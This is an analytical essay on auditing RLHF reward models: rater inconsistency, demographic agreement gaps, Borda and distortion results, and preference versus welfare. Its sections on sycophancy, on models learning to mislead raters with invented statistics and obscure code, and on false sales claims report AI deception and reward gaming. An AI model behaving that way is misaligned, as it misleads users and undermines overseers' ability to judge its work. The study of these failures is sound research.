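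Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in PRISM where a person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical.

Of the 44 cases in which someone rated the same reply inconsistently, 25 were attributed to the person having no real preference. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 cases, people seemed to apply different standards at different times. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. This classification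 is a matter of judgement. PRISM also shows people several replies at once, so the greeting's score may have depended on the other replies.

People's ratings can also change with a prompt's wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

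People can also disagree because they understand the task differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Asking each of them twice won't reveal the problem, because both answer consistently. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists unclear guidelines, fatigue and finer rating scales as further causes of disagreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) adds cases where the material doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more.

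An earlier study shows that different kinds of disputed label have different causes. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight reward models. On about 26% of pairs, at most three of the eight agreed with the label. Three new annotators, who could also call both responses good or both bad, then judged 160 pairs and explained their choices.

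Yeh and colleagues attributed to plain mistakes 64% of the cases where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label. Mistakes explained only 2% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed with each other. In those cases, the main causes were different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that depend on personal taste (28%).

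Yeh and colleagues reversed the label on each pair where all eight reward models had scored the unchosen response higher, and removed a group of pairs in which both responses were often bad. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 72% to 83%, but they apparently tested each model on its own version of the data, so part of the gain may come from an easier test.

### What more labels would cure

If each person independently matches the majority view 80% of the time, a majority of five people matches it 94% of the time. This holds only if every label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains. Most of the causes above break that condition.

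| Cause of disagreement | Effect of more labels from similar people | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and careless reading | The errors mostly cancel | More labels, or better training and checks |
| No real preference | The split approaches 50:50, unless something like screen position tips it | Allow ties |
| Unclear instructions | The auditor measures a mixture of readings more precisely | Rewrite the instructions |
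| Too little information | The raters keep guessing | Add context or drop the pair |
| Different standards or values | The auditor measures the split more precisely | Report the split |

Removing unreliable raters can also change whose views count. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything 100 will look consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

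### Agreement by demographic group

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models agree with some groups more than others. They used nine reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to score preference pairs from PRISM, which records each participant's demographic details. They then calculated an agreement rate for each group's pairs. The gap for an attribute such as age is the highest group's rate minus the lowest. They cross-checked the results on a second dataset, CIVICS.

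The table summarises their results for the nine attributes. The last column counts the reward models with a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

| Attribute | Average gap (points) | Range across reward models | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
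| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Employment status | 3.7 | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |

The more groups an attribute has, and the smaller they are, the larger the gap between the highest and lowest rates will be by chance. Religion has about ten groups and gender has three, so their gaps are not directly comparable. One reward model had a 10.1-point gap for religion that was not statistically significant. The tests may also count too many gaps as significant, because a standard chi-squared test treats pairs as independent even though many come from the same person.

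A real gap in accuracy between groups can also have causes other than the reward model. Each group has its own noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any scorer could reach given how inconsistent the group's labels are. If individual labels match the group's majority view 80% of the time in one group and 72% in another, a scorer that always matched each group's majority would still show an 8-point gap. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so some groups may have asked harder questions. To separate these explanations, an auditor could have people from every group judge the same pairs, with some pairs judged twice by the same person.

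Li and colleagues also propose a fix. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then retrained the reward model to score these answers more equally, with a penalty to keep its parameters close to their original values. The average gap across the nine attributes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another.

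The repair lowered average scores on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning by 4.6 points for the first model and 8.6 for the second. Li and colleagues note that, without the penalty, a reward model could satisfy the fairness objective by giving every response the same score. They report that agreement improved for groups that the reward models had served badly and sometimes fell slightly for others. They also chose the best version using the test data, which tends to inflate the results. A language model's imitation of a Buddhist's or a pensioner's answer may be a stereotype, so equal scores for such answers don't guarantee equal treatment of real people.

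### Comparing reward models with opinion surveys

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used opinion surveys instead of choices between replies. Its main source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Seven reward models scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted each model's scores for a question into percentages that add up to 100 and measured how far these were from the percentages of each group that chose each answer.

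The seven reward models differed a good deal in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between two models. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompt instructions meant to steer a reward model towards a particular group did not remove its biases.

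Converting scores to shares complicates the comparison. A reward model whose scores barely differ gives every answer a similar share, so it will look close to any group whose opinions are evenly divided. Doubling all its scores would change the result but keep its preferences in the same order. Part of the common ranking may therefore reflect how divided each group is. An auditor could check this by rescaling the scores to see whether the ranking of groups changes.

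Comparing scores across prompts can also mislead. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model scored identical responses higher when the prompt described a white or male person. That difference may not affect training, because a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt cancels out. According to the paper, the finding that matters is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses written for the version of the prompt being scored, so training encourages the policy to treat the people described in the two versions differently.

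### How a good average hides a minority

Suppose 10% of users want advice that refers to their religion and the other 90% mostly don't. On pairs where only one reply contains such advice, the minority chooses that reply 90% of the time and the majority 20% of the time. A reward model that always scores the other reply higher matches the majority's choice on 80% of these pairs and the minority's on 10%. The overall agreement rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%, which looks fairly good.

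For the minority, this is a severe exclusion error. A regression on everyone's choices would miss it, because people as a whole prefer the reply without religious advice. A policy trained on the reward model would stop giving the advice, even to users who want it, unless something in the prompt changed the score. The auditor can find the error only by analysing the minority's choices separately.

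Dialect may be a real case of such disagreement. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists examples in which a reward model reversed its choice when the text was in African American Language instead of White Mainstream English. If speakers of African American Language would not reverse their own choices, the reward model is failing them on text they might well write.

### When votes leave out how much people care

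Even a perfect count of everyone's choices can leave out how much each person benefits. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from response A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 5 from B and nothing from A. If everyone chooses the response that benefits them more, A wins 60% of comparisons. But the average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for B.

The comparisons contain no trace of this difference in strength. If the 40% gained only 1 from B, its average benefit would be 0.4 and A would be the better choice, yet every vote would be the same. No method that sees only these votes can choose correctly in both cases. (The calculation assumes that benefits to different people are comparable and that people choose what is good for them, which is a separate question.)

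Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, passing mood or instructions. Their example is a chatbot for university applicants. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

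Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in these circumstances, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda counts. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses, over all the people who might judge it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

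The reason is fairly simple. When the fit is as good as possible, the wins that the formula predicts for each response match the wins it actually had. Leaving aside a small technical penalty on large scores,

sum over b of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of people who choose a over b, and a response gets half a win against itself. The right side is the Borda count of a multiplied by the number of responses. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

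A response's Borda count depends on which other responses people compare it with. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, and the reward model ranks it first. Without C, the reward model would rank A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among Borda's known failures that it can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

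A Borda ranking orders responses by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each response. Ordinary rating noise may roughly meet these conditions, but they fail when a group has a strong interest in one particular response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes an advantage, because letting the people with the most extreme views decide would be dangerous.

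### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit a training method can lose in this way. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. Choosing A in the 60/40 example gives a ratio of 2.0/0.6, or about 3.3.

They assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses with some randomness:

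P(a person chooses A over B) = sigmoid(k × (benefit of A − benefit of B)).

The constant k measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. The randomness helps because people with little at stake choose almost at random, while people with a lot at stake nearly always choose the same way. Dividing the benefits in the 60/40 example by 5 makes them fit the scale. With k = 5, the majority then chooses A 73% of the time and the minority chooses B 99% of the time. A wins 44% of comparisons, so B, the better response, ranks first. With k = 20, the majority chooses A 98% of the time, and A ranks first with 59% of comparisons.

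Some loss is unavoidable because the sigmoid flattens out. Once a person has a 99% chance of choosing a response, a larger benefit can hardly raise that probability. Suppose k = 5, and 2.5% of people gain 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. Everyone else gains 0.01 from each of the others and nothing from the special one. Votes between the special response and any other split almost exactly 50:50, but the special response's average benefit is about 2.5 times as large. If there are many responses and each person makes one comparison, no method can identify the special one.

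In general, no method in this setting can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10. For standard RLHF with no limit on how far the policy moves from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most D², or about 6.4 for k = 5. Its guarantee is strictly worse than D, and for large k the distortion can reach roughly k.

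Developers normally train with such a limit, and the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with k. The reward model fits the pairs that raters saw most often, at the expense of accuracy on rare ones. If the policy can produce only rarely compared responses, it is trained on the least accurate scores. Gölz and colleagues' proof requires a large mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those the policy can produce, and they leave open how bad RLHF can be without one. An auditor can look for this mismatch by checking whether the comparisons cover the responses the policy writes.

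An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a score, achieves the best possible guarantee, D, even with the limit. It looks for a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other policy within the allowed distance.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that RLHF usually loses this much. Nobody knows k for real raters. The model also assumes that a person's randomness depends only on how much is at stake, but a rater who is tired or has misread the instructions will choose erratically whatever the stakes.

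### Choosing whose judgement to test against

The simplest standard is the majority label. It removes many individual mistakes, takes little effort, and gives one agreement rate that developers can compare. But it treats a 51:49 split the same as a 99:1 split, and the audit leaves out the views of a minority outvoted on every pair. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some demographic groups. A majority label therefore works best where people share a standard and differ mainly through mistakes.

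An auditor can instead keep the distribution of labels and test the reward model's calibration on each pair. This needs many labels per pair, since with ten raters the standard error of a 70% share is about 14 points. A 70:30 split could also mean either that 70% of people firmly prefer A or that everyone chooses A 70% of the time. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. On HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, an ordinary reward model scored the unsafe response higher on 25% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Their best version, which scored responses by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution, reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This worked because people who cared about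 safety disliked the unsafe responses. The rule isn't a neutral way to settle disagreements, because it would also reject a harmless response that a small group strongly dislikes.

Results by group expose exclusion errors that the other two standards can hide. But they require enough people in each group, and raters may not want to disclose their religion or ethnicity. A demographic category can also miss the relevant difference. In the Pell Grant example, that difference is income, so results by age or gender would probably look fine. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results.

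A panel chosen to represent the users, or the public, corrects for some kinds of people being more likely to become raters. It is expensive, and someone has to decide which population it should represent. It also doesn't protect a minority from being outvoted, since a group that makes up 10% of the population gets 10% of the votes. Recruiting extra people from small groups makes the results for those groups more precise, and weighting can restore the correct proportions in the overall figure.

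None of these choices recovers the strength of people's preferences. The auditor could ask raters how much each response would matter to them, but people use rating scales differently, and those who want to influence the result have a reason to exaggerate. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each rater is easier and helps somewhat. Gölz and colleagues note that if a method can link several choices by the same person, it may be able to detect a small group with a strong preference, even when the overall votes are evenly split.

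## Preference and welfare

A reward model that agreed with every held-out choice in every group of users would pass the audits described so far. A policy trained on it could still leave people worse off, because people sometimes choose responses that are bad for them. Experiments can show cases where this happens. Economists and philosophers have also long studied how much a person's choices reveal about their welfare, and much of that work applies to raters.

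### Flattering answers about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

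The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be an average gap in percentage points, because a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of an affirming reply on seven-point scales.

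| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but didn't significantly change its influence on them. Many described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair.

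A test based on approval would count the affirmation as an improvement, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. A test based on engagement probably would too, since participants were also more willing to return to the affirming chatbot.

Each participant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments saw only one kind of reply, so the results don't show how often people would choose the affirming reply over the other. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had people compare replies, they chose the flattering one only about half the time. But those raters were judging answers to other people's questions, while participants in Cheng and colleagues' third experiment were reading about their own behaviour. If that explains the difference, paid raters' choices will understate how much users like flattery about themselves.

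Willingness to apologise is only a partial measure of welfare. Some participants may have been right in their real conflicts, and someone whose partner mistreats them may be better off not making peace. The measure also reflects the other person's interests. Participants reported their intentions immediately after the conversation, and nobody checked what they did later. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the effect may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. They are therefore strong evidence that affirmation changes people's judgement while earning higher ratings, but weaker evidence that it makes their lives worse.

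### Training that makes raters less reliable

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check people's approval against it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with two 7-billion-parameter language models, which are small and old by current standards. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices. The other wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

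Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward based on human judgements of answers to the kind of question the model was trained to answer. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated their raters, who usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

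| Training reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

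The models' accuracy barely improved, although raters approved of their work more often. In one version of the question task, the raters did worse than chance. They spent about as much time on each answer as before, and slightly more on each program, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

The trained models had become better at making wrong outputs look right. They gave consistent arguments for wrong answers, sometimes with invented statistics, and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find.

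If an auditor used these verdicts as held-out labels, the labels would contain inclusion errors, and the audit could even favour the worse scorer. The reward based on two simple tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts on programs, while the full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49, so an auditor comparing the two would have chosen the simple tests. But when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the models misled raters far less often.

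These results come from two tasks and from raters with little time. More time or better tools would probably help raters, but newer models may also be more persuasive. The direction of the change matters more for an audit than its exact size. Labels collected before training can overstate how reliably people will judge what the trained policy writes.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

A shopping assistant's false claim can please a customer until the product arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings given immediately in this situation with ratings given once the customer knows the outcome.

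One study created an online shop where the chatbot could see the products' features but the customer could not. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer's benefit was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if their purchase didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 would get a benefit of 0.8.

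One chatbot learned from preferences expressed straight after the conversation. The other learned from preferences expressed after a simulation had revealed something about how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customer during training, but 200 people then tried the finished chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
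| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An auditor who collected only immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the chatbots, but people strongly favoured the second after learning the outcome.

Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in what the rater has to predict. Let U(s) be the benefit to the customer if the true situation is s. An immediate rating reflects

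the average of U(s) over the situations that the customer thinks likely after reading the answer.

The chatbot can raise this average by making the customer too optimistic. With a simulated outcome, the rating instead reflects

the average of U(s) over the situations that the simulator thinks likely.

If the simulator doesn't see the chatbot's answer when it predicts the situation, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. The simulator can still make mistakes, but the chatbot's answer doesn't cause them.

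The experiment supports this account, but its standard of benefit is unusually clear because the researchers assigned each customer a requirement. In ordinary use, people often don't know exactly what they need, and no formula gives the value of what they get. The purchases were also imaginary, and the researchers tested people on only ten scenarios.

### When choices are evidence of welfare

Many economists measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, and infer what they prefer from what they choose. In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) objected to using a single preference ordering to describe a person's choices, represent their interests and welfare, and summarise what they think should be done, because these can all differ.

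Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, summarise the distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. People act from sympathy when another person's good or bad fortune affects their own welfare. They act from commitment when they have another reason, such as a principle, even if acting on it makes them no better off. Suppose a rater rejects a useful answer about avoiding tax because she thinks tax avoidance is wrong. Her choice comes from commitment, so it doesn't show that the answer would make her or the person who asked worse off.

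Even people who are entirely self-interested can choose badly. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that welfare is not the same as getting what one prefers, but they defend using preferences as fallible evidence of welfare.

A person's preferences are good evidence of their welfare only if they are choosing for their own benefit, have true beliefs about the options, and can competently judge what would benefit them. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch examines whether an account of this kind can support public policy. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) objects that stating these conditions is not enough, because someone still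 has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough.

Sarch's objection applies to preference data too. In one estimate of reliability, from Wen and colleagues, raters misjudged between 31% and 43% of outputs even before training. The raters then became less reliable as the policy changed, so a single estimate would soon have been out of date.

Not everyone accepts that preferences are only evidence of welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the view that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences they would have if properly informed. Hausman (2012) argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* that even informed and rational preferences don't constitute welfare. Both sides can agree that an uninformed choice may not show what is good for someone, which is the more common problem with preference data.

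### Choices made under suitable conditions

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that relies on only some of people's choices. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions of the choice, such as the time allowed or the order of the options. The analyst excludes choices made in conditions where there is independent evidence that people misunderstood their options. One of their examples is an American in Britain who steps into the road after looking only left. The pedestrian doesn't want to be hit by a car, so the analyst shouldn't count the step as a choice to be hit.

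The method ranks option x as better for a person than option y if, among the choices that remain, the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person chooses x under some conditions and y under others, the method leaves the two unranked.

Suppose each rater chooses between two responses after a minute, then chooses again after checking the facts. The two choices match on 700 of 1,000 pairs and differ on the other 300. A reward model agrees with the quick choice on 80% of the 700 pairs and 60% of the 300, so its overall agreement with the quick choices is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. Where the two choices differ, the model agrees with the checked choice only when it disagrees with the quick one, which is 40% of the time. Its overall agreement with the checked choices is therefore 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%.

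If there is good evidence that the raters misread responses in the first minute, the auditor should use the 68%. If neither condition is clearly defective, Bernheim and Rangel's method would leave the 300 pairs unranked, and the auditor would report 80% on the other 700. The 74% includes many choices that the same people would reverse.

The method can't correct a mistake that people make under every condition. An analyst also has to decide which choices to exclude, and may be too quick to call a choice a mistake because they dislike it. So the evidence of a misunderstanding has to come from outside the choice. For example, the auditor could ask raters a factual question about each response and exclude a rater's choice if they answer incorrectly.

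### A rater with one minute

When a paid rater has a minute to compare two answers to a stranger's question about debt, the rater's preference is evidence about the stranger's welfare only if the rater is aiming at the stranger's good and knows enough about the stranger to recognise it. A self-interested rater would finish quickly and collect the payment, and that choice would reveal nothing about the stranger.

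| Condition | How it can fail for the rater | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The rater aims at the user's good | The rater follows the instructions, applies a personal principle or hurries | Ask the person who wrote the question to choose too |
| The rater has true beliefs about the answers | Nobody has checked the claims or the calculations | Supply the facts and ask again |
| The rater can judge what would help the user | The rater doesn't know the user's income, debts or goals | Add this context, or use a debt adviser |
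| The conditions of choice are suitable | One minute is too short, or the first answer on the screen has an advantage | Allow more time and swap the order |

Users who vote on replies to their own questions know more about what they want than strangers do, but they may be more easily swayed by flattery and no better at spotting false claims. Since neither group is better in every respect, an auditor could test the reward model against both groups' preferences and examine the pairs of replies on which the two groups disagree.

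### What choices alone can't identify

An auditor can't tell from raters' choices alone which ones reflect what benefits people and which are mistakes, even if the raters are well chosen and the data is unlimited. To infer what benefits people, the auditor has to assume something about the mistakes they make, and vice versa.

Suppose w(A) is how much response A benefits a person and m(A) is how much the person mistakenly overvalues it. If choices depend on the sum of the two, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

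P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(w(A) + m(A) − w(B) − m(B)).

Suppose a frank answer has a benefit of 1, which people value correctly, and a flattering answer has a benefit of 0.5, which people overvalue by 1. They will choose the flattering answer with probability sigmoid(1.5 − 1), or 62%. A perfectly fitted reward model will learn a score of 1 for the frank answer and 1.5 for the flattering one.

People would make exactly the same choices if the flattering answer had a benefit of 1.5 and nobody was mistaken about it. No held-out test on choices can distinguish this case from the one in which people are mistaken, because the reward model predicts the choices perfectly in both. The auditor needs other evidence, such as whether the claims in each answer are true, or which answer people choose once they know that.

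In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how reward inference is affected when the assumed model of human behaviour is slightly wrong. They focused on inference from demonstrations, in which a program infers a person's goal from how they perform a task. They measured the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between what people do and what the model predicts.

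Their first, discouraging result applies to any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. However small the permitted divergence, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within it and for whom every recorded action is the most likely one, yet the program infers a badly wrong goal. The squared error in the goal's parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible settings.

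Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the behaviour only at the actions recorded in the data. They can make a recorded action far more likely than its neighbours while hardly changing the overall distribution, because the affected range is narrow. Real people are unlikely to have biases that fit a dataset this precisely. The construction also needs continuous actions, so it doesn't directly apply to a choice between two responses.

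Hong and colleagues' second result is more hopeful. It assumes that the probability of the observed behaviour is "strongly log-concave" in the parameters of the goal, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards by at least a fixed amount k everywhere. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, a person who has come to prefer chocolate to vanilla never switches back. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / k) × average divergence.

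If k is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit. Simulated people with short-sighted or mistaken beliefs fitted this pattern, and so did a model built from ten people's attempts to land a spacecraft in a video game. However, Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, derive exact conditions for the error in the inferred reward to stay below a threshold. They reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the reward. The effect depends on the kind of error. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), earlier work found that the assumption that people always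 choose optimally tolerates no error, while the Boltzmann model, which makes better options more likely but not certain, tolerates a range of specific departures. The Bradley-Terry formula is the Boltzmann model for two options.

Another difficulty is that raters may still be learning what a good answer looks like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose choices improve until they are, on average, almost as good as the best option. Their behaviour can show which option they prefer in each situation, but generally not how they rank the others. The paper's guarantees about the full reward rely on further assumptions about how people choose while they learn.

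None of this shows that reward models are usually far wrong about welfare. The favourable result holds only if people behave much as it assumes, and a strong, consistent taste for flattery is a large departure from that. A developer who reduces the gap between actual and assumed behaviour can expect a better reward model if the assumptions hold, but a high agreement rate isn't evidence that the gap is small.

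### People's own judgement or agreed standards

One response is to stop treating preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant should then behave as a good assistant would, even when the user would prefer something else.

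They also argue that much preference data already works this way. Raters who follow instructions to choose the more harmless response are applying a standard rather than expressing their preferences as users, and the reward model learns an approximation of that standard from their judgements. On this view, a rater who rewards a convincing lie has applied the standard of honesty badly, so the auditor can overrule the label. The auditor would have much less reason to do so if the target were the rater's preference.

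Defenders of preference data reply that users are usually the best judges of their own aims. A doctor may know which treatment adds more months to a patient's life, but the patient decides whether those months are worth the side effects. Under other measures of welfare, experts, developers or officials make this decision, which invites paternalism. A developer may also have a commercial interest in how its assistant's role is defined.

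Requiring agreement from those affected is meant to limit this danger. But people will disagree about what a good assistant does, so any procedure for choosing a standard has to combine their views, which raises the same difficulties with majorities and strong minority preferences. General standards also need interpretation. For example, "be honest but considerate" doesn't specify how bluntly to criticise someone's first novel.

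The two sides disagree less about typical errors than this suggests. A customer who needs an 8K television doesn't want an assistant to say falsely that a cheaper one has 8K resolution. That answer is wrong both by the standards of a good assistant and by the customer's own informed preference.

They disagree more about a user who knows that an answer is flattering, understands what it might do to their judgement, and still wants it. If welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, the answer may well be good for that user. Someone who shares Hausman's view can deny this. A role-based standard might forbid the answer either way, perhaps because of its effect on the other person in a quarrel. An auditor can report how often informed users make this choice without settling the dispute. Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't measure this, because nobody explained the effects of affirmation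 to participants and then let them choose.

### Comparing additional measures

The natural method to start with is informed choice, in which the auditor marks the false claims in each response, adds any missing context, and asks raters to choose again. Raters still make the decision, and the new agreement rate is easy to compare with the original. The main weakness is that the auditor selects the facts. Telling raters about every factual error but not about an answer's clarity would bias their choices.

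Delayed ratings can reflect information that nobody had at first. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer, then to rate it again when a related email suggests that they may have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of about 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair. Trust changed in 40 pairs, and in 32 of those it fell. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

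The study was small and exploratory. The fall in trust (p = 0.045) would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing five ratings. High first ratings also have more room to fall than to rise. Most of the conversations concerned homework, and a matching email didn't prove that the participant had used the answer. The study provides stronger evidence that delayed ratings are feasible than that people generally lose trust in what chatbots tell them.

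Delaying ratings helps only if people find out what went wrong. A shopper who thought a television was 8K eventually learns that it isn't. But someone a chatbot wrongly reassured after a quarrel with a friend may lose the friend, blame them, and still rate the advice highly a month later, so the delayed rating could repeat the original mistake.

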